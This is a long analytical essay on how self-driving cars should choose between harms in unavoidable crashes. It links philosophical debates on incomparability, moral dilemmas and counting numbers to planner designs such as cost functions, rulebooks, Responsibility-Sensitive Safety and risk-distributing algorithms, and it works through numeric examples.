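A car that cannot stop has one pedestrian to its left and another to its right. The planner estimates that each pedestrian would have a 40% chance of dying if hit, and that the car will hit both if it goes straight. By these estimates, left and right are equally bad, so the designer needs only a tie-break. Any improvement to one side, however slight, would settle the choice. If the risk on the left fell to 39%, for example, the car should go left.

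Suppose two people have stepped off the kerb in front of a self-driving car. If the car brakes in its lane, it will hit both, and each has a 30% chance of dying. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will hit a man standing there, and he has a 50% chance of dying. Swerving has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.5 against 0.6, but it endangers someone who was safe. A designer could weigh all this and conclude that neither option is better.

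To find out whether the options are equal, cut the risk to each of the two pedestrians from 30% to 29%. Braking is now slightly better than it was. If it used to be exactly as good as swerving, it must now be better than swerving. Yet the designer will hardly think that one percentage point has settled whether to redirect danger to a bystander. Ruth Chang calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form:

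1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

Joseph Raz applied the test to a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would not clearly be better than the musical one. Raz concluded that the two are incomparable.

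Chang thinks many such options are comparable through a fourth relation, parity, alongside "better", "worse" and "equal". To apply Chang's argument to the crash case, suppose the impact on the pavement is made gentler by small steps until it leaves the bystander with a bruise. Swerving is then plainly better than hitting two people, so the options are comparable. Chang holds that a small change along one dimension cannot make comparable options incomparable, so braking and swerving must remain comparable as the impact is returned step by step to its original severity. Since neither is better in the original case and they are not equal, they are on a par. A sceptic will notice that this argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle about the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to make the difference, although removing enough of them does.

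Other philosophers see no need for a fourth relation. John Broome thinks "better" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, so it may be indeterminate which path is better. Others think one path is better but nobody can tell which one, and that would make the case epistemic again. The small-improvement argument rules out a tie only for someone confident of its first and third steps, and a designer who is merely unsure which path is better isn't justified in that confidence.

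### What a cost function does to the comparison

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. It is easy to compare braking and swerving by expected deaths, but hard to tell which is morally better overall. A designer who programs the car to minimise expected deaths gets a definite result by making the easier comparison.

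Chang also notes that parity is possible only if values do not behave like real numbers, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other. The scores in a cost function are real numbers. Suppose the planner adds up expected deaths and a penalty *p* for moving danger to a bystander. Braking scores 0.60 and swerving scores 0.50 + *p*, so the car brakes if *p* is above 0.10 and swerves if it is below. At exactly 0.10 the two options tie, but the one-point improvement would break the tie, so no value of *p* produces parity.

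The designer could use a range for *p* instead, say from 0.05 to 0.30. Swerving then scores between 0.55 and 0.80. Braking scores 0.60 before the improvement and 0.58 after it, both within that range, so the improvement no longer decides between braking and swerving. But if the bystander's risk fell from 50% to 49%, the range for swerving would become 0.54 to 0.79. This overlaps almost completely with the old range, so comparing the ranges would not rank the milder swerve first, even though it is plainly better. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that ranges of value cannot represent parity and offers a mathematical proof. A planner could avoid this fault by testing each value of *p* separately and preferring a path only if it scores better under all of them. It would then rank the milder swerve above the harsher one but leave braking and swerving unranked, so the designer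 would still have to specify what the planner does next.

### Two duties and only one that anyone can keep

A man falls into the road in front of a robotaxi on a narrow bridge. The car can hit him or break through the railing with its passenger inside. The company that runs the car has a duty to give its passenger a safe journey and a duty not to run the man over. This is a genuine moral dilemma if the company can fulfill either duty but not both, and neither duty overrides the other.

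Many philosophers think there can be no such case, because a few plausible principles turn it into a contradiction:

1. The company ought to protect the passenger.
2. The company ought to protect the man in the road.
3. It cannot protect both.
4. Anyone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. (Philosophers call this agglomeration.)
5. So the company ought to protect both. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
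6. Anyone who ought to do something is able to do it. ("Ought" implies "can".)
7. So the company can protect both, which contradicts step 3. (From 5 and 6.)

Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman keep the principles in steps 4 and 6 and conclude that steps 1, 2 and 3 are never all true. In their view, either one duty overrides the other, or the company's real duty is to protect one person or the other.

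Bernard Williams kept the dilemma and gave up agglomeration, so that a person may have a duty to do each of two things without having an impossible duty to do both. E. J. Lemmon gave up "ought implies can" instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong went furthest in looking for reasons to doubt the principles without relying on dilemmas. Without such reasons, the argument remains unresolved. A reason to doubt "ought implies can" might come from a case where a company sends out a car with worn brakes and it cannot stop at a crossing. It seems natural to say that the car ought to have stopped, although by then it could not. Conee's side can reply that the company's duty was to replace the brakes, which it could have done.

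Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that rules can produce dilemmas without being faulty, because a set of rules is consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. "Never endanger the passenger" and "never hit a pedestrian" are consistent in this sense, since a car can obey both on almost any street. Their consistency doesn't settle what a car should do on the bridge, but Marcus also thought that dilemmas give people a reason to act so that fewer arise. For a designer, this means making the car slow down earlier. Other philosophers, following Aquinas, separate dilemmas that people bring on themselves by earlier wrongdoing from those that arise through no fault of their own. If a car speeds past parked vans and then has to hit one of two children, the dilemma is of the first kind, and the clearest wrong was the speeding.

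A second argument against dilemmas relies on neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can". If the company ought to protect the man in the road, and doing so means failing the passenger, then it ought to fail the passenger. But it also ought to protect the passenger, so the same act is both required and forbidden. The encyclopedia entry describes this as the stronger argument because its principles look more like truths about the meaning of "ought". Defenders of dilemmas usually deny that a duty to perform an act extends to everything the act entails. A paramedic ought to treat a crash victim, which is possible only if there has been a crash, but it does not follow that there ought to have been a crash.

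People who deny that true moral dilemmas exist have most trouble with symmetrical cases. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, so neither duty can override the other. Deniers say that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, just as someone who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does no wrong by saving either. This reply is less convincing when morality forbids every option, as it may when every path means driving into somebody. A duty to "hit the left pedestrian or the right one" sounds odd, but "hit no more than one" sounds better, and a car's planning software could follow it.

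### Guilt, regret and making amends

Williams and Marcus also used moral residue, the guilt or remorse that remains after a person has chosen, to argue that moral dilemmas exist. Sartre's student would rightly feel guilty whether he left his mother or stayed and let others fight. Guilt is fitting only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong either way.

Deniers reply that this argument is circular, because insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that the student did wrong. Some painful feeling is certainly fitting, but it might be regret, which, as with the medic, doesn't require wrongdoing. Guilt may also be fitting even when someone has done nothing wrong. In the encyclopedia entry's example, Bill is driving carefully and has the right of way when a seven-year-old on a sledge shoots out of a side street and dies under his car. Bill could not have seen the boy and was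 not at fault, yet he feels something very like guilt. Most people would think less of him if he said that he owed the parents nothing.

A car feels neither guilt nor regret, so any moral residue, such as a duty to make amends, falls to the company behind it. Philosophers on both sides of the debate over whether genuine dilemmas exist accept that people can owe amends without having done wrong. W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a small promise to help a person in need should make it up to whoever was let down. The company in the bridge case should therefore expect to explain itself to the injured person or the family, and to compensate them, whether or not the dilemma was genuine. But setting aside money for compensation would not justify carelessness in deciding how much weight the car gives to pedestrians' lives.

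### Choosing by lot

When two people face the same risk and the car can spare only one, a random choice gives each an equal chance. It is harder to say whether chance should decide between groups of different sizes. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, describes six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin, even if it were 50 against one. To the claim that five deaths are worse than one, he has David ask "Worse for whom?" Taurek argues that nobody suffers five deaths, because each of the six stands to lose one life.

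Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could use it himself without wronging anyone, so a stranger who owned it could likewise give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may give priority to his own life because it is his, but that this doesn't permit a stranger to give David's life the same priority. Parfit also denies that saving the larger group slights the person left out: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that a coin toss has some value because it gives David a chance, but thinks the four extra lives outweigh it.

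Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, identifies the principle behind Taurek's coin as giving each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes the middle position that numbers count, but a coin toss may be right if the groups are close enough in size. Jens Timmermann proposed a lottery in which each person has one ticket and the whole group is saved if any member's ticket is drawn. The table below compares the three rules when the choice is between saving five people and saving one. The last column gives the chance of survival for someone who does not yet know which of the six people they will be.

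| Rule | Each of the five | The one | Expected survivors | Place unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 100% | 0% | 5 | 83% |
| One ticket per person | 83% | 17% | 4.33 | 72% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 | 50% |

*Save the Five*, a recent reply to Taurek, builds on that last column. Six people are about to go to two islands, five to one and one to the other, and a die roll has already decided who goes alone. The rescuer does not know the result and can send a ship to only one island. Suppose the rescuer could instead choose separately for each person whether to save them only if they are the one alone, a one-in-six chance, or only if they are among the five, a five-in-six chance. Each choice affects nobody else, so the rescuer should pick the better chance every time. Doing that for all six amounts to sending the ship to the five. A follower of Taurek could reply that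 the rescuer should flip a coin after all once they know who is where. *Save the Five* answers that learning a stranger's name or face seems far too minor to cancel a duty to save five people.

A programmer is in much the same position as that rescuer, since nobody knows a year ahead who will be standing where. Even Taurek allows numbers to count in a case like this. He imagines a Coast Guard captain whose ship belongs to all the islanders, and he accepts that the islanders might agree in advance to save the larger number, because that gives each of them the best chance. But he adds that if a few people live at the south end and know that most live in the north, the policy does not serve them equally, and they could fairly hold out for lower payments or some other benefit. Cyclists and motorcyclists, unlike bus passengers, usually travel alone. A rule that always spares the larger group would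 put more of the risk on them, so they would have a claim to something in return.

These arguments also concern whom to rescue, whereas a car in a crash is about to hit someone. They apply most directly when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two groups, and give much less support to swerving into a bystander who would otherwise be safe.

Choosing at random also raises a practical problem. If the planner made a new random choice on every planning cycle, its swerves to left and right would largely cancel out, and the car might go straight on and hit both people. The planner would have to choose once and keep to the result. It should also record how it made the choice, so that investigators can check whether it was fair.

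### Whether any answer will do

Some choices are still wrong in a case said to have no correct answer. This is clear when one option is the least bad, or when a right option exists that the designers have not yet found. When two options are tied, the car may take either, but it may not hit both people. Some ways of breaking ties are also unacceptable. If every car in a fleet breaks ties by swerving away from oncoming traffic, the people on the pavement are always the ones hit. A lottery avoids this pattern, which is a better reason to use one than any that could be found in a single crash.

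When options cannot be ranked, whether a choice between them is justified depends on the standard used. Amartya Sen's standard of maximisation requires only that no available option is better than the chosen one, so both braking and swerving would be justified. Chang requires some positive relation between the options, such as parity, so the company would have no justified choice between the two paths if they were truly incomparable. Both views still rule out some options, such as braking in a way that puts each pedestrian at a 30% risk when the car could brake at a 29% risk to each.

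When either option is permissible, a series of choices can also lead to a bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a musician who switches to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and so on. Each switch looks permissible, but together they ruin her prospects. A planner that switched paths on every cycle would similarly lose braking distance. Broome thinks that someone who has chosen law over music should normally stick with law. The planner should also keep its first path unless another becomes clearly better.

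In a genuine dilemma, every option is wrong, so it is a mistake to say that any answer will do. Some options can still be worse than others, and Sophie would do worse to let both children die than to choose one to save. Lin's case of the girl and the grandmother looks like a dilemma because he calls both choices ethically incorrect. But if designers must ignore age, as he thinks the IEEE's code requires, there is no reason to prefer one swerve to the other. Hitting the grandmother because of a coin toss could then be defensible, while hitting her because she is old would not be, even though she dies in both cases.

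## How a set of ethical rules steers a car

Designers have to express their decisions about hard cases in a form that the planner can compute. The rule "Do not endanger bystanders" can become a boundary that no path may cross, or a penalty in the score of any path that goes near a bystander. Designers can also rank the rule above comfort and delay, so that these affect the choice of path only after the planner has reduced the danger to bystanders as much as it can. These forms lead to the same driving on most trips, but in a no-win case they can send the same car towards different people.

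### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a car that only has to follow a lane smoothly. Its controller predicts the car's position at a series of moments over the next few seconds and minimises the cost

*J* = *C*₁ Σ *e*² + *C*₂ Σ |Δ*δ*|

Here *e* is the car's distance from the intended path at each moment, and Δ*δ* is the change in steering angle from one moment to the next. A large *C*₁ keeps the car close to the path, even if that takes sharp steering, while a large *C*₂ makes the steering gentle and lets the car drift slightly from it.

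Collisions could go into this formula as a third cost, but Gerdes and Thornton see two problems with that. If the cost of hitting a pedestrian is millions of times that of turning the wheel, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme steering. Treating a collision as a cost also implies that enough smoothness could make up for it. They therefore write the duty to avoid collisions as a hard constraint, so the planner considers only paths that miss every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle.

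In mathematical terms, a no-win case is an infeasible problem, one in which no path satisfies all the constraints. Each constraint the designers add makes such cases more likely. The usual remedy is a slack variable, which measures how far a path breaks a rule. The planner then minimises

*J* + *W*₁*s*₁ + *W*₂*s*₂ + *W*₃*s*₃

where *s*₁ is the extent to which the path breaks the first rule and *W*₁ is a very large weight on breaking it. While some path obeys every rule, all the slack variables stay at zero and only *J* matters. When no such path exists, the planner takes the one with the smallest weighted violations. The car follows duties until they conflict, and then it weighs costs.

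Gerdes and Thornton propose three rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would break either of the first two rules. Gerdes and Thornton replace the ban on harm in Asimov's first law with a ban on collisions, because a car's sensors can sort objects into categories far more reliably than they can predict injuries. They accept that the result will sometimes be worse overall, for example when the car causes great damage to property to avoid bruising a pedestrian.

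Weights can only approximate this order of priority. If the weight on the first rule is 100 and the weight on the second is 10, hitting a pedestrian receives the same penalty as hitting a vehicle ten times as hard. Designers can widen the gap between the weights, but only until the calculation becomes unstable again.

Gerdes and Thornton would treat most traffic law as a cost, because drivers do. People roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked van. In a simulation with an obstacle blocking the lane, a car with the lane lines as hard constraints stopped and blocked everyone behind it. When crossing the centre line had a low cost, as in a passing zone, the car went round on the left, though the constraint against collisions would still have prevented this if another car had been coming. Where the driver can't see far enough ahead to pass this way, they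 suggest using the hard shoulder. This deals with Lin's branch across the highway, but only because the designers decided in advance that the passenger's wish to keep moving could override the law.

### Scoring and ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, describe a system in which no situation counts as infeasible. They argue that sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car must still choose the least terrible one. Each rule in their system is a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score, with zero for full compliance.

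The way a rule measures violations matters most when the car has to break it. Suppose a rule for a 45 km/h limit gives a score of 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. If a car has to speed for one second, slowing down again would not improve its score. Censi and colleagues therefore score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes as hard as it can when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

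A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some of them unranked against each other. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better. Suppose a car comes up to an obstacle in its lane. The top rule is to avoid getting blocked. The next two rules, to stay in the lane and to leave enough room beside the obstacle, are not ranked against each other. The lowest rule is to keep the path short. Squeezing past within the lane and crossing the line are then both better than getting stuck, but the rulebook does not rank these two options against each other.

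A single cost function cannot leave two paths unranked in this way. If the rule about room measures it in centimetres, squeezing through with slightly more room is better than the original squeeze, but the rulebook still does not rank it against crossing the line. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and a rulebook produces it without using ranges of weights.

The car still has to take one path, so developers add priorities until they can rank every path. In a test, the nuTonomy team ranked staying in the lane above keeping clear of other vehicles, and the planner stayed in its lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle. When the team reversed the two priorities, the car crossed the lane line. A rulebook at least records which priorities came from law or ethics and which an engineer added so that the car could choose a path.

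Censi and colleagues prove that developers can change the rules in three ways without reversing an earlier strict preference between two paths. They can rank two rules that had no order between them, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse existing preferences. This is a problem for ethics because a duty that everyone overlooked at first may belong near the top, and the developers would then have to check the car's behaviour again.

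### Strict priority

If every rule in a rulebook has its own rank, the planner compares paths as a dictionary orders words. It looks at the second rule only when the first is tied, just as the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Engineers combine this "lexicographic" order with model predictive control, in which a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. On each cycle, the controller:

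1. finds the lowest risk that any path gives the highest-priority group, such as pedestrians;
2. discards every path that does not achieve that minimum;
3. repeats the process for the next group, using only the remaining paths.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, describe a planner of this type, which ranks road users and reduces collision risk for the highest-ranked first. They say such methods offer verifiable safety guarantees but often need careful tuning and depend on policies fixed in advance.

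Strict priority has no unstable weights, but it lets a tiny gain on a higher-ranked rule outweigh any loss on a lower-ranked one. Suppose the pedestrian's safety ranks above the passenger's. One path gives the pedestrian a 1.0% risk of death and the passenger a 50% risk, while another gives the pedestrian a 1.1% risk and the passenger none. The planner takes the first path. A designer can avoid this by treating pedestrian risks within 0.2 percentage points of each other as tied, so that the planner takes the second path. But the size of that tolerance determines how much extra pedestrian risk the car will accept to save a passenger, which is the trade-off the ranking was supposed to rule out.

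### A supervisor for everyday conflicts

Suryana and colleagues use thresholds instead of ranks. Their supervising software gives a car behind a cyclist three scores, one each on behalf of a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the road and falls as the car moves over the centre line. The cyclist's score drops when the car comes within eight metres, and drops further once the car has spent more than five seconds that close. The driver's score starts to fall after ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The threshold for replanning is 0.7 for all three scores.

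In the one simulated case, the car without the supervisor stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. The planner then lowered its penalty for the other lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the manoeuvre, then recovered.

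The supervisor detects that one party has a complaint, but it has no method for deciding whose complaint should win. In the simulation, the lower penalty on the other lane settled this in the driver's favour. The scores are not neutral either, because with the constants that Suryana and colleagues chose, the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line, about the width of a car. They leave to future work how to choose between conflicting reasons and when it is safe to pass if traffic is coming.

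### Assigning fault instead of ranking victims

Intel's Mobileye division took a different approach in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which defines when a car is to blame for a crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin with a car surrounded by other vehicles, much like Goodall's car at the red light. A car that had to avoid such positions could never leave the car park. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

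RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

1. Stay far enough back never to run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not count on other drivers to yield just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, as long as doing so does not cause a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum gap to the car in front:

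*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *w* the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time and must then brake at *b* or more. The car in front can brake no harder than *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is then about 23 metres. If the rear car must brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 14 metres. If it must allow for the car in front stopping instantly, the gap grows to 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine how much one driver may trust another.

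Once the gap is shorter than *d*, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. The proof proceeds by induction from one safe moment to the next. No rear-end crash can happen while the gap is safe, and when it stops being safe, the required braking either restores it or stops the rear car in time. The rear car therefore never hits the front car, provided the front car brakes no harder than *B* and doesn't reverse. Similar formulas cover sideways movement, and there would be no crashes if every road user obeyed all of these rules.

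*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It points out that the original proposal states its rules as equations of motion, not in formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences.

In a no-win case, the fifth rule matters most. The car may swerve only if it still meets its obligations to everyone else on the road. If every swerve would endanger a third party, the car must brake and stay on course, and whoever created the danger is responsible. The car never compares possible victims, so it doesn't need to estimate how badly each would be hurt. But the person who created the danger may be a six-year-old chasing a ball, and the rule requires the same response whether there is one child in the road or five.

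Lawlor (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from moral philosophy in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path if doing so would put others at risk. He thinks even people who would divert the trolley should accept this, because moral and legal responsibilities are divided differently on the road than in the trolley case.

A rulebook can treat crashes that are the car's own fault as worse than crashes that others cause. Censi and colleagues tried this with a planner for a Renault Zoe. While the Zoe was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, they made two simulated vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards the car. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down.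 When at-fault collisions counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

The experiment shows that the order of the rules changes the target, but the crash was unavoidable only because the team had limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. At that rate, the Zoe needs 12.9 metres to stop. At the 8 metres per second squared that a car can manage on a dry road, it would have stopped in less than 6 metres.

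### Sharing out the risk

RSS ignores how badly each person would be hurt. A planner from the Technical University of Munich puts this at the centre. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The planner generates many paths and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. One test is whether a path exceeds a maximum acceptable risk.
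3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that has any.
4. The car follows the path with the lowest cost, and the cycle begins again.

Normally the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no path is fully valid, the cost includes only risk.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner first estimates each vehicle's or person's change of speed in the impact, which depends on the two masses. In a collision between a 1,500-kilogram car and a cyclist who weighs 80 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 95% of the total change and the car 5%. A formula fitted to American crash records converts the change of speed and the point of impact into a probability of serious injury. It has separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles. Geisslinger and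 colleagues deliberately leave out age, sex and other personal characteristics, as well as damage to property.

They combine five ethical principles, one as a limit and the other four as parts of the cost:

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Maximum acceptable risk | Whether the path exceeds a limit, in which case the car may take it only if nothing better exists |
| Least overall risk (*J*_B) | The average risk across all road users |
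| Equality (*J*_E) | The average difference in risk between any two road users |
| Protection of the worst-off (*J*_M) | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility (*J*_R) | A discount on the risk to people who created the danger |

The cost of risk is then

*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

where each *w* is a weight. To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking traffic law. Someone who causes a collision outside their own area bears some of the blame, and the planner gives the risk to that person less weight. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of their mass. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a computer cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

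The responsibility term is meant to ensure that the car never gains by endangering the person at fault, but the formula printed in the 2022 version does not guarantee this. It divides the risks in *J*_B by the number of road users but does not divide the discount. With five road users and a discount of one half, the weight on the risk to the person at fault is 1/5 − 1/2, or −0.3, so extra danger to that person lowers the cost. Dividing the discount by the number of road users as well would solve the problem.

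Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, or slightly more, but left other road users much safer, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group, since nearly all the others were close to zero.

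The simulated crashes give weaker support. The total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The ethical planner's lower risk scores are also partly to be expected, because it was minimising much the same quantity that the comparison measured. The team left out the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The tests therefore could not have revealed the flaw in that principle's formula.

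### Protecting whoever is worst off

The third term in the Munich formula comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society arranges its rules to benefit its worst-off members. He reached this "maximin" principle by asking what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be. In 2017, Derek Leben proposed basing an entire collision algorithm on maximin. In his abstract on PhilArchive, he presents the algorithm as an alternative to the utilitarian solution. He also applies maximin to other machines, such as search-and-rescue drones, in *Ethics for Robots*.

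Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes the procedure. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. If two actions tie, it ignores the tied figures and compares the next-lowest chances, and if everything ties, it chooses at random.

In one example, a car can brake and hit four pedestrians, each of whom would have a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall and leave its passenger with a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. The car brakes because the lowest chance of survival for any one person is 5% if it brakes and 1% if it swerves. On average, 1.19 of the five people survive, compared with 3.97 if it had swerved. If the pedestrians each had a 1% chance and the passenger had a 5% chance, the car would swerve.

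*Philosophical Disquisitions* reports Leben's answers to several objections. One is that the rule rewards people for being fragile, since the passenger escapes only because the wall is slightly deadlier than the car. Leben replies that such cases are too rare to make anyone give up a seat belt, which helps in every other crash. Another objection is that too many people die. He replies that any moral rule will give strange results if people apply it consistently, and that this one looks less strange from behind the veil of ignorance.

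Geoff Keeling argued in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that there is reason to reject Leben's answer to how a car should distribute unavoidable risk. The example suggests one possible reason: the number of pedestrians doesn't affect the calculation, so the car would also hit 40 people to raise the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 5%.

The veil of ignorance may not support this either. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the five people in the example would have a 24% chance of survival if the car braked and a 79% chance if it swerved, so they would surely choose the swerve. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning against Rawls in the 1970s. Rawls held that people behind the veil have no basis for assuming equal chances. His claim is easier to accept for designing a whole society than for planning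 how cars should crash, because car designers have statistics on who gets hit and how often.

### One crash under different rules

The figures in this example are invented. Two pedestrians are in front of a car that cannot stop. If the car goes straight, each pedestrian has a 0.4 risk of death. If it swerves right, it will hit an uninvolved cyclist, who has a 0.6 risk of death. If it steers left into a barrier, the car's only occupant has a 0.7 risk of death. The occupant's risk is 0.01 on the other two paths.

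| Path | Each pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 | **0.4** |
| Swerve right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.01 | **0.61** | 0.6 |
| Barrier | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

A planner that minimises expected deaths swerves into the cyclist, with 0.61 expected deaths. One that minimises the highest risk to any individual, as Leben's does, goes straight on, where that risk is 0.4. A third planner is not allowed to steer into uninvolved people and minimises expected deaths among the remaining paths. It therefore rejects the swerve and chooses the barrier, with 0.70 expected deaths, over going straight on, with 0.81.

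All three planners have the same information, and each of their rules sounds reasonable on its own. The third planner's rule also depends on who counts as uninvolved. Neither the occupant of a robotaxi nor the cyclist caused the emergency. A designer could answer that the occupant chose to travel in the vehicle that creates the danger, while the cyclist did not. If that answer fails, the constraint also rules out hitting the barrier, and the car goes straight on, as Lawlor would want.

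Gerdes and Thornton's collision rules steer the car into the barrier, because a barrier is neither a person nor a vehicle. They would do so even if the occupant were certain to die, since the occupant does not appear in them. Strict priority for pedestrians and cyclists gives the same result. RSS would keep the car going straight if hitting a barrier counts as causing another crash.

The Munich formula takes more arithmetic. Every path is far above any plausible limit on acceptable risk, so only the risk terms count. Suppose that all the collisions are certain, that harm means the risk of death, and that nobody receives a discount for responsibility. With a weight of 1 on each principle, the costs are:

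| Path | Average risk | Inequality | Worst harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | **0.87** |
| Swerve right | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Barrier | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.23 |

The car goes straight on. To make it hit the cyclist instead, the designers would have to give the average risk nearly five times the weight of the other two terms. No set of weights would send it into the barrier, because the barrier is worse than the swerve in every column. None of the three terms depends on whether the car has turned towards someone who was safe, so adjusting their weights cannot reproduce a rule against doing so.

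### How a sensor error changes the choice

Suppose one pedestrian stands behind the other and the car detects only one person. It calculates 0.41 expected deaths for going straight and the same figures as before for the other two paths.

| Rule | Choice with both pedestrians detected | Choice with one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Cyclist (0.61) | Straight on (0.41) |
| Lowest individual risk | Straight on (0.4) | Straight on (0.4) |
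| No steering into uninvolved people, then fewest deaths | Barrier (0.70) | Straight on (0.41) |

When the car fails to detect one pedestrian, all three planners choose the path with the highest true number of expected deaths, 0.81. The second planner makes the same choice as before, but only because it doesn't count people.

The error could also be partial, with the car assigning a probability *q* to the second pedestrian's existence. Going straight would then cause an expected 0.41 + 0.4*q* deaths. The first planner hits the cyclist if *q* is above 0.5, and the third chooses the barrier if *q* is above 0.725. If the estimate of *q* varied between 0.70 and 0.75, the third planner would switch paths from one cycle to the next, so it would need to commit to one, as it would after a lottery.

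Gerdes and Thornton designed their rules with such errors in mind. If the car fails to detect the second pedestrian, its choice doesn't change, because hitting even one pedestrian counts as worse than hitting any number of barriers. But the rules depend heavily on the car classifying objects correctly. If it mistook both pedestrians for bags of rubbish, it would detect one object straight ahead and another to the left, and the rules would give it no reason to hit the barrier instead.

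### What the tests have covered

The algorithms behind Gerdes and Thornton's examples have run on real test vehicles as well as in simulation, but the conflict in those examples was between an obstacle and a lane line. NuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". They didn't report how a ranking of that size behaves, and they regard nearly every priority below human safety as open to debate.

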